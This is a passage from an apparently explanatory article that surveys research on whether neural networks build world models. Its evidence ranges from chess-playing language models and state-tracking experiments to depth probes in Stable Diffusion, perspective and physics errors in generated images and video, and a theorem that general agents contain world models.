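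In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and changed other parts of the training. They trained one version of their network to predict both the planet's movement relative to its star and how the network's own activations would change from one moment to the next, then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its predicted force directions scored an average of 0.54 against the true ones, compared with 0.34 for a plain network. Force learning can therefore improve without abandoning the bins, but the result came from a single pre-training run and is still far from Newton's law. The version that learned forces best was also not the one that forecast orbits best.

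### Whether fine-tuning hides what the network knows

A network might represent the state well and still fail Vafa and colleagues' test because fine-tuning doesn't use that representation. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) showed that adjusting all of a network's weights can damage good features. On inputs very different from the fine-tuning data, adjusting all the weights can work worse than freezing the network and training only a new linear output layer.

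Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a network simple enough for them to calculate the outcome of fine-tuning. Depending on the size of the initial weights, fine-tuning either reused what the network had learned or proceeded as if the earlier training had never happened. The balance of initial weights between layers did not affect the solution the network reached in its first task, but it changed how the network learned the second. So two networks could perform identically before fine-tuning and still transfer differently. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affect transfer in image classifiers and in transformers trained on arithmetic.

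Vafa and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500, and the transformer's Othello scores barely changed after 50. They therefore probably didn't stop too early or too late, but fine-tuning may still have bypassed the model's internal representation of the board. Repeating the tests with the network frozen and only a new linear output layer trained would help test this. In Othello, such a layer should easily learn whether the player to move has more discs, because it can compute the answer from a weighted sum of the "mine" and "yours" readings that linear probes already find. If a frozen orbit network also yielded good force vectors, that would mean the fine-tuning caused the original failure.

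Vafa and colleagues can reply that people use these networks by fine-tuning them, so a representation of the state that fine-tuning doesn't use is of little practical help. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, and their results are about how a trained network learns new tasks. On that reading, the orbit experiment shows that this network, fine-tuned in this way, was a poor starting point for learning forces, but not that it lacks a representation of the state. MIT quotes Vafa making a similarly limited claim about foundation models. He says the question is "have they done it so far?" and not whether they can.

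Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found the force in the activations with linear probes, but they neither edited it to see whether the predictions changed nor fine-tuned the network to predict forces. Fine-tuning both of their networks on Vafa and colleagues' force task would test whether the one with the short context learns it faster.

They also relied on knowing the answer when they chose the context length. They tried two positions because Newton's law needs only a position and a velocity. Researchers looking for an unknown law would have no such guide and would probably choose the network that predicted best. In these experiments, that was the network with the long context, which had learned Kepler's ellipses.

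## What general-purpose language models keep track of

The networks described so far each learned from one kind of data, such as game records, taxi routes or orbits. General-purpose language models like GPT, Gemini and Claude train on many kinds of text, and only a small part of it is chess games. Such a model might learn to work out a position from a list of moves, or it might learn only which moves people tend to write next. Because companies keep the weights of the strongest models private, most of the evidence about these models comes from what they write.

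### Chess results from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, users found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played good chess if they gave it the start of a game record and let it continue the text. A commenter in the forum thread *OT* put its peak rating at around 1800. This is only an informal estimate, but it would make the model a good amateur player. Chess ratings measure relative strength. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score this share of the available points:

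1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 400 points thus means a score of about 91%.

Chat models generally did worse. The forum discussion *sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board* describes ChatGPT playing a very good opening and then losing track of the board. When a user gave Microsoft's Bing chatbot a ten-move game and asked for the final position, it put quite a few pieces in the wrong place. The Spectator reported that models at an exhibition in August 2025 also opened sensibly and later made serious errors. Most of those games, however, ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

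The benchmark *LLM Chess* (December 2025) let models ask for a list of the legal moves, but only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random. OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, was rated just 758. *LLMs vs Chess* (Ozsvald, January 2026) reported that GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7 and a DeepSeek model each lost six games to the lowest level of the engine Stockfish. Karvonen's small chess network had scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting.

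The results from October 2026 are much better. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had three models, all at high reasoning effort, play 32 games each against chess engines. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a rating of 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. On the same scale, which follows the ratings of the chess website Lichess, the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

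*ChessBench* (2026), a summary of a benchmark of that name from July 2026, also rates Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149. If the two scales were the same, the October player would score 99.8% against the July one. The scales differ, but probably not by a thousand points, so much of the gap must come from how the testers prompted the model and how much reasoning they allowed. *LLM Chess* likewise found that performance varied widely with prompt and conversation format. A rating therefore describes a model in a particular setup. None of these tests includes GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so they are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

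### What a list of legal moves can show

Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote the *ChessBench* summary, so its figures deserve more caution than a research paper's. The summary attributes the models' weak play to the lack of an adequate internal board. Part of its evidence is a measure called coherence, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence, 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.890, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.810 and Claude Fable 5 with 0.764. Since neither share can exceed 1, at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move, and at most 19% of Gemini's did.

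Playing legally and playing well are at least partly separate abilities. Gemini had the highest rating, though its coherence was well below that of GPT-5.4, which was rated 1029. These figures don't support the claim that weak play follows from illegal moves.

The summary's main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. With the list, the model no longer has to work out where the pieces are or apply the rules to them. The improvement could come from skipping either step, as noted in the summary. A model can also copy a move from the list without knowing the position, yet Opus still failed to do so 27% of the time. Some of its failures must therefore have had a cause other than not knowing the position, such as writing moves in the wrong notation.

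The version of Opus tested is also unclear. A model that made legal moves only 8% of the time would have a coherence of at most 0.08, far below the scores of the leading models. The result therefore comes from a much weaker model or a much harder setup, and it can't explain why the leading models occasionally make illegal moves.

### Three explanations of an illegal move

Suppose that Black captured White's bishop on c4 some time ago, and a model playing White now moves that bishop to f7. There are at least three possible explanations. The model may not represent the board and may have chosen the move because it often follows similar openings. It may have tracked the position and then made an error, such as missing the capture. Or it may represent c4 as empty but not use that information when it chooses a move.

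The table shows what each explanation predicts in four kinds of test.

| Test | No board | Board lost over a long game | Board not consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count illegal moves at each stage of the game | They begin once the game leaves familiar openings | They increase with the number of moves | They can occur at any stage |
| Ask for the position after a list of moves | Wrong after most unfamiliar lists | Right after short lists, wrong after long ones | Right |
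| State the position in every prompt | Fewer illegal moves throughout | Fewer illegal moves late in the game | Little change, if the model also ignores the written position |
| Supply the legal moves | Fewer illegal moves | Fewer illegal moves | Fewer illegal moves |

Giving a model the legal moves should help under all three explanations, so it can't show which is right. Counting illegal moves by stage of the game is not much better, because games become both longer and less familiar as they go on. Users of early chatbots saw a good opening followed by a confused middle game, which fits the first two explanations equally well.

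Asking for the position is more informative. Cooper's PGN-to-FEN benchmark (2025) does this with pretrained language models. The model reads a game record in PGN, the usual format, and has to produce the exact FEN, a one-line description of the position. A wrong answer is hard to interpret, however, because a single misplaced pawn counts as a failure even if everything else is right.

*Tracking World States with Language Models*, also from 2025, instead compares the legal moves that the true and predicted positions allow, so a misplaced pawn that blocks nothing counts as a small error and a misplaced king as a large one. By this measure, too, the models had trouble keeping a coherent position over long sequences. The measure can be too lenient, though, because a wrong board can still allow exactly the right moves. Vafa and colleagues' Othello networks often produced such boards.

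*Chess-World-Model* tests more than the final position. After every move, a network has to give 75 facts: the contents of the 64 squares and 11 other items, such as castling rights and the side to move. A single error makes the answer wrong. The benchmark includes random games cut to the length of human ones, so it can separate the effect of strange positions from that of long games. On human games, networks with more than about 18 million parameters did little better than networks of that size. On the shortened random games, clear differences between designs remained up to the largest size, about 43 million parameters, and a test that used only human games would have missed them.

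At the two smallest sizes, recurrent networks did far better than transformers. All of these networks were trained from scratch on this one task, so the results are evidence about what each design can learn, but not about whether a general-purpose transformer tracks positions when it plays.

To separate the second and third explanations, testers could wait for an illegal move, copy the conversation up to just before it, and ask the model for the position in that copy. If the model still places the bishop on c4, the move was legal on the reported board, which points to a lost board. If the model leaves c4 empty, it probably had the information and didn't use it. It might also have used the right board but misapplied the rules, so testers would need to ask separately where a bishop on that square could go. They would use a copy because a model that writes out the position in the original conversation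 can then read it.

### A board kept in text or code

Writing things down lets a transformer get around the limit that keeps Othello-GPT from updating its board after each move. If a model writes "Black's knight is now on c6", those words become part of its input, and every layer can use them from then on. A reasoning model, which writes at length before it answers, can update a position this way move by move.

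Bhaskar and colleagues' results suggest that recent models can track a position for at least a few moves. They asked each model for a line of best play from 1,000 positions taken from human games. GPT-5.6-Sol's first move avoided a serious mistake in 86.8% of the positions, and its whole line avoided one in 61.5%. Each move after the first has to fit a position that the model was not given. A model that couldn't track the pieces could hardly get so many lines right, but the models used high reasoning effort, so they may have tracked the pieces in text.

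If a model writes down the board position, the model and its text together keep track of the state, and the network alone may not. This matters little to someone who only wants legal moves, and it helps someone who wants to check the board, because written notes are much easier to read than activations. But the written position still has to be right, and the model has to use it.

Ordinary software can also keep track of the state for the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that runs the model in a loop and handles tasks such as state management. *A Harness for LLM Chess* describes a program built by a hobbyist who had watched chatbots produce rooks from nowhere and capture through other pieces. The program stores the board for the chatbots. Games played this way contain no illegal moves because the program, rather than the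 model, enforces the rules.

A model can also write such a program itself. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, October 2026) gives each model an hour to write a C++ bot that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra came first, though its bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest bots written by people. During a match, the bot keeps track of the game. To write code that does this correctly, the model needs to know the rules, but it doesn't need an internal picture of any particular match. In chess, a model that can run code could replay the moves with a standard program and get the exact position every time.

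### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

Bhaskar and colleagues mainly studied their own model, Queen, which plays at a rating of 2697 and explains its moves in English. Queen joins SmolLM3, a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters, to a network from the chess engine Leela. Queen receives the current position at every turn, so it never has to work out the position from the earlier moves. Leela's network processes the position, and added attention layers let the language model use that network's activations while it writes.

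The researchers first froze both networks and trained only the connection between them, along with new tokens for the squares and pieces. Some training questions were about the current position, such as which pieces are on the g-file, and others were about the position after one to eight further moves, which the model had to work out. On new examples, it correctly answered 99.97% of questions about where pieces would stand after those moves, and 96.07% of questions about what those pieces could then do, such as which checks were possible. So with suitable training, a language model can update a position over a few moves when it starts from a good representation of the board.

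Next, the researchers fine-tuned Queen on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, after which its rating was 1782. In each of seven more rounds, Queen analysed the positions its candidate moves led to, another language model combined these analyses into a better explanation, and Queen trained on the result. These rounds raised its rating to 2697.

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the rating falls from 2697 to 514 without the network from the Leela chess engine, but those ratings come from two different versions of the model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from the early version, rated 1782, because repeating the later rounds would have been expensive. They replaced it with a complete written list of the pieces and their squares.

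The figure of 514 is also an imprecise measure of that model's strength. It seems to be the lowest value the method can give, because the paper marks it with an asterisk and lists the same marked figure for another model that lost all 32 of its games. The results on 1,000 tactical puzzles are more informative. The early version avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 73.9% of them, compared with 9.7% when it had a written board in place of Leela's network.

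A language model can represent the whole board and still play badly, so weak play is poor evidence that it doesn't track the board. Leela's network computes much more than where the pieces are. On its own, it reaches a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown, and its activations also carry information about legal moves and tactics.

A second test bears more directly on whether a model uses the board information it has. When the researchers kept Leela's network but skipped the training questions, the model's rating was again 514, and it avoided a serious first mistake in only 1.3% of the puzzles. The activations available to the model contained everything it needed, but it had not learned to use them.

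### Tracking changes described in words

Ordinary text also describes states that change. To continue a story sensibly after "Anna put the key in the drawer, and Ben moved it to his coat", a reader has to know that the key is in the coat. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early study of whether language models represent such facts. Later researchers cite it as evidence that the models' activations contain information about the situation a text describes.

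Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes can read places and times from language models, but this is a different kind of knowledge. Warsaw's location doesn't change as a story develops, so a model can learn it once and store it in the weights. To track the key, the model has to compute something new from the text it is given.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how models track state in a task the researchers could control completely. The model reads a series of rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give the resulting order after each one. Many other tracking problems, including simulating simple machines with a fixed set of states, can in theory be rewritten as rearrangements of five objects. The researchers mostly used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it on sequences of 100 rearrangements.

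For example, three cups stand in the order ABC. Someone swaps the first and second cups, then the second and third, then the first and second again, and finally the first and third. A person would follow the swaps one at a time and get BAC, BCA, CBA and ABC. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of this method in the models, but they found two others.

- In the first method, each layer combines neighbouring groups of moves. One layer merges the first two swaps into "the first cup goes to the end" and the last two into "the last cup goes to the front". The next layer merges these results and finds that the cups are back where they started. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves, since 2⁷ = 128.
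- The second method begins with a shortcut. The model works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. An even number leaves only three of the six possible orders, ABC, BCA and CAB. The model then chooses among them by combining groups of moves, as in the first method.

The researchers identified the methods by probing each layer and by replacing activations with those from a sequence that began differently. Which method a model learned depended on its design and earlier training, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. Both kinds of model were accurate on sequences up to about the length they had trained on, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond that. Models that used only the first method generally handled longer sequences better.

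The second method combines a heuristic with a systematic computation. The results also show that a network can have a working method for tracking a state and still lose track of it in long sequences, as a chatbot might in a long game of chess. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods to follow situations in ordinary language.

### Representations that form in context but go unused

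The third explanation of an illegal move, that the model represents the board but doesn't use it, has a close parallel in experiments with words. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid or along a line, then wrote out a random walk in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. A model can gradually infer from the walk which words are neighbours. Earlier work had shown that language models' activations come to reflect this kind of layout, with neighbouring words getting similar vectors. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open-weight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

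They first asked the models to continue the walk. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour as the next word when the walk was the start of their own reply, but struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new reply. The layout was just as clear in their activations in both cases.

Next, the researchers added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and asked for the partner of a new word. The open-weight models got about 40% right on the 4×4 grid. For a rule with one step, a model could get 33% by naming any word that had appeared next to the given one. When given a written list of each word's coordinates, some models got more than 75%, so they could learn the rule itself. The grid's layout was less clear in the activations for the examples than in those for the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that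 the representations are largely "inert", meaning the models form them but can't use them for a new task.

Written reasoning helped only partly. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models did better than the open-weight models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, the two Gemini models made almost no errors. When Lepori and colleagues removed the written reasoning from these two, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell, but those of the smaller Flash model sometimes rose. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

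*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models from seven families performed better, without further training, when they were shown up to 32 solved examples of the whole task before the question. Each example had its own walk and a different arrangement of words, so the models couldn't simply copy the answers.

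The solved examples did not make the layout easier to read from the activations. To test whether the models used it more, Matsutani and colleagues erased it by removing the few directions in which a probe could find it. This did more damage than removing the same number of unrelated directions, and the difference was larger when the model had seen solved examples. The examples also shifted attention from the pairs that define the rule to the walk. The models still only partly used the layout, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out words that could not be the answer.

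Solved examples also helped general-purpose models predict legal moves in Othello. That result is harder to interpret, because a randomly chosen empty square is a legal move about 41% of the time. The models might have learned from the examples only to choose empty squares, without becoming more likely to use the colours of the discs.

The difference between continuing a text and answering a message may help explain how language models' chess play has changed over time. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a game record, while chat models usually have to reply to a user who describes the game. Researchers could test this by giving an open-weight model the same games in both forms and training probes to read the board position from its activations. If the probes worked equally well in both cases but the model made more illegal moves in replies, then it would be representing the position but often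 not using it to choose moves.

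## Pictures: colour, depth and perspective

A language model can make a picture by writing a program that draws it, such as one that places a red circle above a green rectangle. Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise and are not language models. A finding about one kind of system may not hold for the other. In both cases, a world model would represent the state of the scene: which objects it contains, how far away they are and where the light comes from.

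### Colour words learned from text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether text alone teaches a model which colours look alike. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, language models that learn by filling in missing words or detecting replaced ones. For comparison, they took 330 colour samples that 51 people had named in a survey and located each one in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look.

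Researchers first checked whether words for similar colours have similar vectors. For the 18 most common colour words, the rank correlation was 0.24 in BERT's best layer, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They also trained linear maps from the word vectors to the CIELAB colour space. BERT's best selectivity, or advantage over shuffled colours, was 0.76.

Much of this structure is already present in simple word statistics. Counts of which words appear next to each colour word gave a selectivity of 0.72. FastText, a much simpler way of turning words into vectors, had a rank correlation of 0.23, higher than the average of 0.19 across BERT's layers. It is therefore doubtful whether the colour map meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's requirement that a world model be learned. Abdou and colleagues also didn't edit the representation to see whether the models use it.

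In newer models, colour representations match human perception most closely in the middle layers and less closely in later ones, according to *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). The paper suggests that the later layers mainly serve to choose words.

### Drawing by writing code

In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked text-only versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write programs that draw shapes, objects and scenes. The drawings included a car-shaped cake and a row of bicycles, with the objects in sensible positions. The models had more trouble with textures, precise shapes, digits and places where one object should touch another.

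The models were much worse at working out what someone else's code would draw than at writing code to draw a subject themselves. People made quick drawings in an interface that recorded each one as code, and the models had to pick the subject from a list. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4 was right 23% of the time for objects and 21% for scenes, and GPT-3.5 was right 23% of the time for objects and 38% for scenes. The models may have learned recipes for drawing common things, or the code recorded from hand drawings may have been too unlike the programs in their training data.

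*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes a test in which the model has to draw an object rotated or upside down, without using commands such as "rotate". A memorised recipe would be little help, because the model has to work out new coordinates for every part.

*WildSVG* (2026) tests how well newer models turn images into SVG, a code format that describes a picture as a set of shapes. On natural images, GPT-5 scored 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Because these models take images as input, their drawings are no longer good evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

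### Depth inside an image generator

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and having the network predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at each step, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this with a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder turns into pixels.

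Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for a representation of depth in the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on flat images with no depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing corrupted and unsuitable ones. They then used two other networks to estimate the depth of every pixel and outline the main foreground object. Linear probes learned to predict these labels from Stable Diffusion's activations.

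To score the outlines, they used the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the predicted area and *B* the labelled one, it is

2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The table gives the results at the last step.

| Measure | Trained network | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground overlap (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.30 at best |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.95 at best |

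The layout appears early. In one example, a probe could outline the foreground object at the second step, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. In another, a probe could read the layout of a hotel room by the fifth step, while the separate depth network could not extract it from the unfinished picture until the eleventh.

Chen and colleagues then edited the activations, much as Li and colleagues had edited Othello-GPT's board. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same but changed the activations until the probe placed the foreground object 90 to 120 pixels from its original position in each direction, in a picture 512 pixels wide. The object usually moved, and its median overlap with the target area was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. Similar edits to depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. Moving the object required editing the early steps,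 since later edits had little effect.

Stable Diffusion therefore represents the scene's layout and uses that representation to produce the picture, though the edits only partly succeeded. But the probes' labels came from networks that estimated depth from the finished picture. A street with faulty perspective can still look deep, so the probes could be accurate even when the geometry is wrong.

### How a picture can look right and break perspective

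In a photograph, parallel lines that run away from the camera meet at a single vanishing point. A simple camera maps a point (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) in the scene to (*X*/*Z*, *Y*/*Z*) in the picture, where *Z* is the distance in front of the camera. Suppose a line starts at that point and runs in the direction (*a*, *b*, *c*), with *c* not zero. After a distance *s* along the line, the picture shows it at

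((*X* + *sa*)/(*Z* + *sc*), (*Y* + *sb*)/(*Z* + *sc*)).

As *s* grows, this approaches (*a*/*c*, *b*/*c*), which doesn't depend on the starting point. The top and bottom edges of a long wall must therefore converge toward the same point.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, found that generated images differ from photographs in their geometry. They first trained a classifier on pixels and kept the real and generated images that it couldn't tell apart. They then trained three more classifiers without giving them the pixels. One received only the lines in an image, another an estimate of how each part relates to the horizon and vanishing points, and the third the outlines of objects and their shadows.

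Each classifier's score is the probability that it rates a generated image as more likely to be generated than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5. On images where the pixel classifier did no better than guessing, the line classifier scored 0.82 for indoor scenes and the perspective classifier scored 0.84 for outdoor ones. The classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on most of the others, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

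A classifier might also pick up harmless differences, such as a generator's preference for certain viewpoints, so these scores don't measure how many images break the rules. But when Sarkar and colleagues mapped the regions that influenced the classifiers, they found real errors, such as two chairs whose shadows came from different lights.

They suggest that generators fail because correct perspective requires distant parts of an image to line up precisely. A roof edge that is off by 2°, for example, misses a vanishing point 1,000 pixels away by about 35 pixels. Each window and brick near the edge can still look fine, and few viewers extend the lines to check. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results, because a generator can represent which parts of a building are nearer without making all its edges meet at one point.

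*ControlVP* (2025) reports that parallel lines in generated pictures still often fail to meet properly, though the models it names, such as Stable Diffusion XL and Kandinsky 3, are not recent. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of newer models, but it tests light. The researchers used photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each lit from up to 24 directions and containing a real grey ball. They covered the ball, asked 16 image models to paint one in its place, and compared the direction of the light on the two balls.

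The median error ranged from 11° for FLUX.1 Fill, released in November 2024, to 35° for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Errors did not clearly shrink over time, though the test included models as recent as Nano Banana 2. The median error was about 12° when the light came from the front and 42° when it came from above and behind.

The models did more than match the colours next to the ball. When they painted two balls in one room, the light on them should have come from slightly different directions, and for 12 of the 16 models the median difference was within 5° of the correct one. Giroux and colleagues cite studies in which people noticed inconsistent lighting in real scenes only when it was off by roughly 30° to 40°. Most of the models' errors are smaller than that, so training a model to please viewers may do little to correct them.

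### Physical errors in generated video

Errors are easier to see when things move. In *Physion-Eval*, Du, Zou and colleagues (2026) had experts examine videos from five leading models of scenes in which physics matters. The experts found at least one physical error in 83.3% of videos shown from an onlooker's viewpoint and 93.5% of those shown from a participant's. *PhyGround* (2026) shows typical examples: objects that hover, solid things that pass through each other and glass that doesn't shatter.

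A video model may nevertheless represent whether an event is physically possible. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three video diffusion models backwards, from finished video to noise, on real and impossible versions of simple events. This approximated the activations each model would have had while generating the video. Linear probes on the best model distinguished possible from impossible videos 81% of the time. Probes on the compressed videos that the models receive as input were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the models themselves must compute the information.

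To test whether the models use it, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time. The probe scored the resulting videos as less plausible, but noise could damage a video in many ways. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested a more specific edit. It took cases in which a generated ball would roll left and pushed the activations in the direction that a probe associates with rolling right. The ball changed direction far more often than with a control edit. This suggests that these models use at least one simple fact about motion, but not that they follow the laws of physics.

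### Why pictures have no legal-move test

A list of moves determines a chess position, but a picture can fit more than one scene. Two roof edges that don't share a vanishing point may belong to buildings that aren't parallel, and a shadow that seems to point the wrong way may come from a lamp outside the frame. An artist may also break perspective on purpose.

*Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026) tested video models on requests to break the laws of physics in specific ways. Veo 3.1 scored 0.113 on these requests, compared with 0.216 on ordinary ones. A low score on the requests to break physics could mean that a model follows physics too closely or that it follows instructions badly.

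Researchers therefore depend on judges and approximate comparisons, both of which introduce errors. In *Principia* (2026), the best AI judge distinguished physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones only 67% of the time, and most judges performed close to chance. Another benchmark, Physics-IQ, compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected problems in 57.6% of its samples. When six models were ranked again on the corrected version, about a quarter of the pairs swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.46). In September 2026, the best of 17 models scored 45.5% on this version, according to *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), a paper by that model's developers.

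Pictures in general therefore have no equivalent of an illegal-move rate, and one odd shadow can't refute a claim about a generator the way one illegal move refutes a claim of soundness. The best evidence comes from tests with a known answer, such as the real ball behind the grey circle. Marcus's example of a generated video that shows an illegal chess move also has a known answer, because anyone can check the move against the rules of chess.

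### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture, so researchers can check their output exactly. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display what it computes as a picture too.

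Kumar and colleagues' main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the software made altered copies of the networks that drew them. Many generations of this produced a network that draws a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same arrangement of neurons, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to match the skull's colour at every pixel. Its picture looks identical to the original.

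In the Picbreeder network, symmetrical patterns appear early, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make one eye wink, and the picture usually remains a skull. In the trained network, such a change distorts the picture in ways that make no sense for a face.

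A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let *b* be a function that makes a dark spot when its input is near 0 and nothing elsewhere. Two eyes at *x* = −3 and *x* = 3 can come from either of these:

*b*(|*x*| − 3)  or  *b*(*x* − 3) + *b*(*x* + 3)

The two formulas give the same results, but only the first contains the symmetry as a rule. Changing its 3 to a 4 moves both eyes outwards, while changing one 3 in the second formula moves only one eye.

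Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind of network a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one regularity, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They regard Othello-GPT's local rules as another example. They argue that such a network will find it harder to learn or create something new, even if its current output is perfect.

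The comparison has limits. Picbreeder's users kept choosing pictures whose altered copies looked interesting, and this may have favoured networks that change in orderly ways. The paper examines only three pictures in depth. Also, training a network on one skull does little to push it to learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it learns a shared rule, but they haven't tried this.

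They also tried ChatGPT's image generator from March 2025. It could draw a man with an extra thumb but failed all three times to draw an ape with one. They take this as a hint that the model has no general procedure for adding a thumb. But it might have one that works less well on hands that are rarer in its training data, and three pictures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Ordinary training doesn't always produce fractured representations. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), small transformers learned to predict sequences produced by several independent processes. The transformers represented each process separately, even when they had enough dimensions to store every combination. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to image networks' training objective to reward regular patterns like those in Picbreeder's neurons.

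## Whether reliability in new situations requires a world model

Kumar and colleagues expect a network with disorganised internals to perform badly in new situations. Engineers have long suspected something similar. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues point out that the proof supports a much weaker claim than the title, because the "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. They prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals.

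### How choices between goals reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues use "world model" in the simulator sense, to mean an estimate of the probability *P* of each next state, given the current state and action. They assume that the number of states is finite, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

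A small example, based on goals in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), shows how a researcher can infer probabilities from an agent's choices. A robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability *p* and then closes again. Suppose *p* is 0.2, but the researcher doesn't know this. The researcher gives the robot goals that can each be met in two ways, and watches its first move. The robot can turn left, after which the door must open on the next push, or turn right, after which the door must stay shut on each of the next *s* pushes.

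| Pushes the door must resist (*s*) | Chance of success after turning left | Chance of success after turning right | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Right |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.26 | Right |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.21 | Right |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Left |

If the robot always makes the best choice, its switch between 7 and 8 pushes means *p* lies between (1 − *p*)⁸ and (1 − *p*)⁷, or between about 0.188 and 0.204. If the robot is only guaranteed to succeed at least 90% as often as the best strategy would, the same switch puts *p* between about 0.181 and 0.211. The researcher can narrow the range with goals that require longer runs of both outcomes.

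Richens and colleagues' own goals ask the agent to bet on whether an outcome will happen at most *r* times in a series of attempts or more often. From the agent's choices they compute an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.05 with goals of 201 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the error is still at most 0.1 with goals of 101 steps. For two-option goals like those in the example, Cifuentes derives an error that shrinks faster, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

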